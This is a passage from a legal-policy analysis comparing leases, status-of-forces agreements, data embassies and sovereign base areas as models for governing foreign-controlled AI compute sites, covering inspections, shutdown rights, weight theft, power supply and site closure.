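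The controlling states' courts might help, as the Guantánamo cases and the UK Supreme Court's ruling on refugees in the SBAs suggest. But courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, and people cannot sue over a training run they don't know about.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that governments could abuse its system, which would centralise AI infrastructure and track researchers. It argues that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system. It suggests multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards.

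Even if that comparison is right, someone still has to supervise the declared facilities. The proposed agreement would have an executive council with the United States and China as its first members. A small council would decide faster, but a country such as the United Arab Emirates could have foreign inspectors in its data centres without a seat on it.

#### The host

The host has a strong claim to enter because its people live next to the site. Host inspectors can be allowed in even when the premises are inviolable, as at CERN. Under the 2010 safety agreement (published in draft as CERN 2010), French and Swiss regulators agree with the laboratory on a programme of visits each year. CERN writes its own safety rules, and the regulators certify that these offer protection equivalent to their national rules. CERN must report significant events immediately, and France or Switzerland may ask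 it to suspend operations in the interest of national security.

The system appears to work. ASNR, France's nuclear safety regulator, reports that French and Swiss officials made two joint visits in 2025 and found CERN's practices satisfactory. But inspections would be much riskier for an AI operator than for CERN, because an inspector might copy model weights.

A right to stop operations is also easier to abuse than a right to enter. Turkey halted work at American listening posts because of an arms embargo, not because the posts were unsafe. An agreement could let the host stop a compute site for 72 hours if the public was in immediate danger, and require a tribunal to approve any extension.

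The cost of a stop would probably be tolerable for most training work, since operators can save a run's progress and restart it. A three-day stop at a 100-megawatt site would cost roughly $4.5 million, at the daily rate implied by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate for a one-year delay. A stop would be much more serious if the site also ran hospital or military systems.

#### The coalition's members

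Members of a coalition would want to audit the site to make sure no partner was using it secretly. More auditors would mean more people who could leak the weights, but a member excluded from the audits would have to share responsibility for work it could not see.

The voting rule matters most for stopping the site. If the members needed consensus to stop a training run, a single government that benefited from it could keep it going. Requiring consensus to continue would let any government shut down a system that its partners relied on in a war.

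A compromise might use chips that run only with a current licence, an idea that Scher and Thiergart mention. In a coalition of six, each licence could expire after a week unless at least four members renewed it, so it would take three members to stop the site. This would require chips that a government could not tamper with, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing ones are secure enough.

#### An independent body

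An independent inspectorate would have less reason to favour the host or any coalition member. It could check the operator's logs and investigate complaints that the governments running the site would prefer to ignore.

States would still worry about spies among the inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Inspectors from several countries could watch one another, though this would not remove the risk.

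The body would also have no police force, so although it could order a site to stop, the host or the coalition's members would have to enforce the order. There is therefore a stronger case for giving it rights to enter and audit sites than for giving it sole power to shut them down. It should also be able to report its findings to the parliaments of the host and the member states, because governments warned in private may want to keep the machines running.

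## Which model would fit which compute site?

No government has published a treaty for a foreign-controlled compute site, so the simplest way to compare the existing models is to apply them to a hypothetical site.

The invented site draws 500 megawatts from the host's grid. If its chips used roughly as much power as those at Abilene, it could hold about 250,000 of them. Of its 400 staff, 40 work for the controlling state's armed service, 300 for a cloud company from that state, and 60, all host nationals, for a local maintenance firm. The cloud company owns the chips and rents some of them to commercial customers. The controlling state owns the weights of the main model. Both states belong to NATO.

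### How many of the staff would a SOFA cover?

The NATO agreement would cover at most the 40 people who work for the armed service, or 10% of the staff. The company's 300 employees would not qualify.

The armed service could not bring the 60 host nationals under the agreement by hiring them itself. Article IX (UK Foreign Office text) says local civilian workers do not count as members of the force or civilian component "for any purpose". Host law also sets their pay and working conditions.

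A clause like Germany's for technical experts could raise the total to 340, but only if all 300 company employees served the force exclusively. If the company assigned 100 engineers to military work and the other 200 to commercial customers, the total would be 140 of the 400, or 35%. A data embassy on the Estonian model would give nobody personal immunity. In an SBA the count would matter much less, because the controlling state's ordinary courts could try all 400 for crimes there.

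These totals leave out people who never visit the site. An administrator in another country may be able to copy or delete the weights, but the NATO definitions cover only a force in the host's territory and the civilians who accompany it.

### What would happen in six incidents?

The comparison also assumes that under the ordinary lease, the controlling state rents the land and has no treaty with the host. It assumes that the SOFA comes with a base-rights agreement on German terms, that the data embassy follows Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, and that the SBA follows Britain's 1960 treaty with Cyprus.

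The engineer who copies the weights and the technician who causes the fire both work for the cloud company. The police want the records of a commercial customer they suspect of fraud, and the regulator wants to stop an unlicensed training run. The host deliberately cuts the power.

No court has applied any of these texts to a compute site, so the results in the table are inferences from the wording.

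| Incident | Ordinary lease | SOFA and base-rights agreement | Data embassy | SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer copies model weights | Host's courts can try the engineer | Host's courts can try the engineer | Host's courts can try the engineer, but police need consent to enter the server room | Controlling state's courts can try the engineer, but need the host's help if the engineer leaves the area |
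| Host police bring a warrant for data | Police can enter and seize it | Disputed: the force controls the gate, but the records are not its own | Police cannot enter. Disputed: whether they can make the company hand over the data | The warrant has no force there, so the host must ask for help |
| A host regulator orders a shutdown | Host can enforce the order | Disputed: the order may be binding, but the host cannot easily enforce it inside | Disputed: host law applies only as a supplement to the agreement | The order has no force there |
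| A fire injures neighbours | They sue the company | They sue the company, unless the force is legally responsible | They sue the company | They sue the company. Disputed: whether the treaty's claims procedure covers a fire that starts in the SBA |
| The host cuts the power | Controlling state may have a contract claim | Disputed: whether the host must supply power | Probably a breach, which can go to arbitration | Probably a breach, which can go to a tribunal |
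| A new government orders the site to leave | The lease and host law decide, and the host can change its law | Notice under the base-rights agreement | Two years' notice | Host has no right to evict |

The host could try the engineer under three of the four arrangements, even though the weights belong to the controlling state. If one of the 40 armed-service employees copied the weights instead, the controlling state would have the primary right to try that employee under the SOFA, provided its military law covered them.

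#### Whose records do the police want?

Article VII of the NATO agreement lets units of the visiting force police the premises they occupy, so military police would control the entrance to the site. It also requires the two states to help each other with "all necessary investigations into offences". The host could argue that this includes investigating the customer's suspected fraud. The controlling state could reply that the rest of Article VII deals with crimes by the visiting force and the people who came with it. Germany's protection for a force's archives would not clearly cover a customer's records, so the host seems to have the better case, although the force would still decide when to let the host's police in.

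The data embassy has a different weakness because its protection depends on who owns the equipment. The Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017) protects only equipment that Estonia owns and the data it stores there. At the hypothetical site, the company owns the machines, so neither the customer's records nor the controlling state's model weights would be protected as archives.

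The server room would still be inviolable. A host court might get around that by ordering the company to retrieve the records from an office elsewhere. The controlling state could argue that searching a server remotely is still a search of the room, which the agreement forbids. The agreement does not settle the point, probably because its drafters had in mind Estonia's own staff maintaining its own machines.

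In an SBA, police from the Republic of Cyprus would have to ask for help, but Britain promised in a 1960 declaration to give them facilities to investigate offences that the republic's courts may try, according to the *Treaty concerning the Establishment of the Republic of Cyprus*. A fraud case between two Cypriots might qualify.

#### Can a regulator stop a training run?

Under Article IX of the NATO agreement, host law determines the rights and obligations that arise from using a building, unless a specific contract provides otherwise. A regulator could argue that these obligations include the duty to license a large training run. The controlling state could answer that the article is about matters such as rent and repairs. The German supplement's exception for internal matters leads to the same kind of dispute.

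The regulator might not need to enter the site. It could instead fine the cloud company or prosecute its managers, since the SOFA covers neither. The same tactic would work against a data embassy.

Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg applies international and European Union law, supplemented "where applicable" by Luxembourg's own. That falls short of an Estonian official's claim to Euronews that the space in Luxembourg is "our territory, our jurisdiction". Under such terms, the controlling state could argue that the host's AI licence requirement conflicts with the purpose of the agreement, while the host could argue that it is an ordinary regulation that fills a gap.

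Under the Cyprus treaty, if the republic passes a law that restricts the official use of equipment by British forces there, it must give "sympathetic consideration" to a request for an exemption. A similar rule for AI licensing laws would at least give the controlling state a procedure for seeking an exemption, though the host could still refuse.

#### Who is responsible for the fire?

The neighbours could use the SOFA's claims procedure only if the force was legally responsible for the company technician's mistake, which would depend on the host country's law. The force might be responsible if it had approved a dangerous battery system, for example, but not if the technician had simply ignored the instructions.

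Under the SBA model, the claims procedure might not apply even if a member of the armed service caused the fire. Annex C of the Cyprus treaty defines a British "force" as personnel "when in the territory of the Republic of Cyprus". Read literally, that would exclude a soldier who started a fire in Akrotiri and never crossed the boundary. Injured neighbours in the republic might then have to sue in the SBA court, or sue at home and face a claim of state immunity. Cyprus could reply that the procedure should depend on where people suffered the damage. A new agreement could avoid this dispute by covering any damage in the host's territory, wherever the cause occurred.

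#### Does the host have to supply electricity?

The NATO agreement makes the host responsible for arranging the buildings a force needs and the "facilities and services connected therewith". The controlling state could argue that electricity is a connected service and that a deliberate cut-off breaks the agreement. The host could reply that it only has to make suitable arrangements, not guarantee power for 250,000 chips. If talks failed, the dispute would go to the North Atlantic Council, where the host has a seat.

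None of the four arrangements would clearly let the controlling state itself reconnect the site. It also could not rely on backup generators for long. They burn about a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so running the whole site would take 3 million litres a day, or around 100 tanker lorries.

A power station beside the site would be a better answer. Brookings notes that American developers are building such plants quickly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The plants still need gas and turbines, however, and the host might control the pipeline.

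### Which clauses would transfer to a compute site?

The primary-right rule would transfer well to compute sites. An agreement could give the controlling state the primary right to prosecute any theft of its model weights, even if the offence was not "solely" against its property. The NATO agreement also lets a host state ask for a member of the force to be removed, and the sending state must then take that person back. A similar rule could be useful if the host suspected an engineer of spying but neither government wanted a trial.

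Claims sharing would need to cover damage caused by more groups of people. The Cyprus procedure already covers damage by locally employed workers, and a new agreement could add the cloud company's staff. The agreement could also require the controlling state to reimburse the host in full, then recover the money from the company or its insurer.

Notice periods would carry over to compute sites, but their length would change. Any member can leave the NATO agreement on one year's notice. A replacement compute site could take up to 42 months to build, so a controlling state would have good reason to ask for about four years' notice.

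The power-station clause in the Cyprus treaty would be worth copying if drafters added fuel shortages and deliberate disconnection to its list of failures. The NATO agreement's customs rules would also be useful. A force can import equipment for its exclusive use duty-free and freely take it out again, and customs officials may check that the goods leaving match the certificate. For a compute site, the certificate could list every chip by serial number. Chips that also served commercial customers would fail the exclusive-use test, so the parties would need to change that test.

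The official-duty rule would transfer badly. Suppose a company engineer makes a fatal mistake while moving a bank's workload to make room for a military one. She was doing her job, but it is unclear whether any of it was official duty. A military commander could not easily certify the duties of someone who takes orders from a private employer. It would be clearer to list the protected tasks, such as maintaining particular servers or carrying out a training run that both governments had approved.

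Rules about entering premises also miss much of the risk. When the NATO allies signed their agreement in 1951, a thief or a police officer generally had to be in the room to take a file, but someone can now copy model weights from another continent. A compute-site agreement would have to forbid the host from ordering anyone, inside or outside the site, to retrieve, change or delete protected data. It would also need a rule for theft by a remote worker, such as requiring both governments to preserve the access logs and extradite the suspect.

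### Could a state create an SBA today?

An independent state could probably cede a small, uninhabited piece of land if its constitution allowed it. Finding a willing state would be much harder, as the dispute over Greenland suggests.

American officials suggested making three new bases in southern Greenland sovereign US territory, according to *US pushes for three new Greenland bases* (Thorsson, 2026). Verfassungsblog argues that only Greenlanders could consent to such a transfer, that the Inuit would have to give free, prior and informed consent, and that President Trump's earlier refusal to rule out force would make the transfer void. Chatham House points out that Denmark's parliament would have to approve the loss of territory, and that an independent Greenland might later try to reclaim it.

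The Straits Times' *US and Denmark reach deal on Greenland, Trump says* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump announced an agreement with Denmark and Greenland that he said had no expiry date. The Irish Times' *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory’s sovereignty* (2026) reports that both governments said the agreement did not cede sovereignty, although the details remained unclear. If they are right, the United States settled for permanent rights on land that remains under another state's sovereignty.

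In January, Chatham House had similarly proposed confirming that the existing base agreements were permanent and would bind an independent Greenland. International lawyers call this kind of lasting right over another state's territory a servitude. A servitude could give a compute site much of the security of a sovereign base area without changing a border.

Permanent rights can still end. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Greenland Matters* mentions the Panama Canal Zone as a possible model. The United States controlled the canal and five miles of land on either side of it for most of the 20th century. Panama had granted those rights in perpetuity in 1903, but after decades of protest the United States agreed in 1977 to give them up.

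#### Could the site use an existing SBA?

Britain could build at Akrotiri or Dhekelia without any new cession of territory. But the hypothetical site has commercial customers, and Britain declared in 1960 that it would not set up or allow commercial enterprises there unless they were connected with military requirements. The 2014 arrangement relaxed that rule for private companies in some zones, but not for Britain itself. Verfassungsblog reports that Cyprus considers the declaration legally binding and Britain does not. The site would also be far too big for the island's grid, so a military site of a few megawatts would be much more realistic.

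Britain could also offer Cyprus a lease-back like the one it agreed with Mauritius for Diego Garcia, but that deal remains stalled. Britain's defence secretary acknowledged in September that the treaty could not proceed without American backing, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026). In November the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed to draw up a shared plan by the end of the year, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026).

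### Could the parties combine the models?

For the invented site, a combination would probably work better than any of the four arrangements alone. The host would keep sovereignty and lease the land to the controlling state. The agreement would also protect the server rooms, cover the staff in a SOFA-like annex and set out a procedure for closing the site.

#### The server rooms

Only the server rooms would need to be inviolable. Host inspectors could still enter the offices, the electrical substation and the generator yard. Firefighters could enter any part of the site in an emergency, as they can under the Estonian agreement.

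The protection would have to cover the controlling state's weights on company-owned machines. A security clause in the Cyprus treaty has suitable wording, under which "United Kingdom property" includes a contractor's property if a British government contract requires it. Commercial customers' records should stay outside this protection, and the company should have to produce them when a host court issues a warrant. Otherwise, people could use the site to hide evidence.

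Inviolable rooms would protect the weights from spies, but they would also hide an unlicensed training run from the regulator. The parties could let a few host engineers see the schedule of jobs and the power use of each hall, but not the weights. If the engineers found an unlicensed run, the host could order a short stop and ask a tribunal to extend it. The controlling state might reject even these terms for military work, in which case the host would have to decide whether it trusted that state enough to accept the site.

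#### The staff

The staff annex could name the cloud company and give the controlling state primary jurisdiction over theft of its weights and over work listed as a protected task. The host would keep primary jurisdiction over other offences, including any that killed or seriously injured someone. It would also keep jurisdiction over its own 60 nationals. The controlling state would need a law allowing its civilian courts to try the company's employees for acts abroad.

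This would give the controlling state less than the immunity that the Philippines refused the United States at its planned AI hub, as The Next Web reported. A host government might therefore find it easier to defend in public.

A coalition could add a clause for admitting new members. In the Cyprus treaty, Cyprus agreed in advance that Britain could extend many of its forces' rights to the forces of another Commonwealth country that accepts the same obligations. The host of a compute site should probably insist on approving each new member, since it might accept one ally's engineers but not another's.

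#### Closing the site

The Cyprus treaty also has a sensible procedure for Britain to leave land that the republic owns. Britain may first remove the buildings and fixtures it put there. Anything it leaves behind goes to Cyprus, which must pay for whatever it uses or sells within ten years. Britain must pay for damage beyond ordinary wear and for any fall in the land's value that the abandoned structures cause.

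If the controlling state left behind an electrical substation and the host connected a factory to it three years later, the host would pay for the value the substation added to the land at that point. If nobody used or sold the substation for ten years, the host would owe nothing. This rule would give the two governments less to argue about than the American claim against France did, because payment would depend on what the host did with the property.

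The chips would be fairly easy to move. At 72 chips per rack, the site would have about 3,500 racks, which would fill about 350 lorries at ten racks each. Brookings notes that some standalone AI chips are small enough to smuggle, so both sides should count the chips before the first lorry leaves. The controlling state should also be able to wipe the storage and destroy the encryption keys as soon as either side gives notice. If the controlling state had let the company keep a copy of the weights elsewhere in the country, the agreement would have to cover that copy too.

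### Which arrangement suits which kind of site?

Brookings argues that governments should decide which kinds of computing can go in which countries, and under what conditions. The legal arrangement could also vary with the kind of computing and the host country.

A defence ministry that owned its chips and staffed the site with its own people could use a SOFA and a base-rights agreement with fairly few changes, mainly added protection for data and a better clause on electricity supply. An existing SBA might also suit the ministry if the site was small enough for the local grid.

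A data embassy would suit a government that wanted to keep essential records or run a modest AI system for its public services. Such a government could afford to own the equipment and would need few staff on site. Estonia began its data embassy on this scale, paying only €200,000 to €300,000 a year for hosting, according to Euronews.

The owner of an ordinary commercial data centre could use a lease with an arbitration clause, insurance and a right to export the chips. The site would not need immunity or its own criminal jurisdiction. If the host government owned the land or the electricity company, the data centre's owner should also ask the government to waive its immunity in contract disputes.

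The combined agreement would suit sites that mix these uses, including many that a coalition might build. It would take a long time to negotiate, but the controlling state could avoid much of that negotiation by separating the military and commercial work. The 40 armed-service employees and the 100 engineers assigned to military work could have their own building under a SOFA. The company could run the rest under a lease, though both buildings would still depend on the same grid.

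Brookings explains that a data centre answering users' questions works better near those users, while training can take place almost anywhere. The controlling state could therefore choose a training site partly for its legal terms, but might have to accept weaker terms in a country where it had many users. If it ran the same model in both places, a thief could copy the weights from whichever site had weaker protection.
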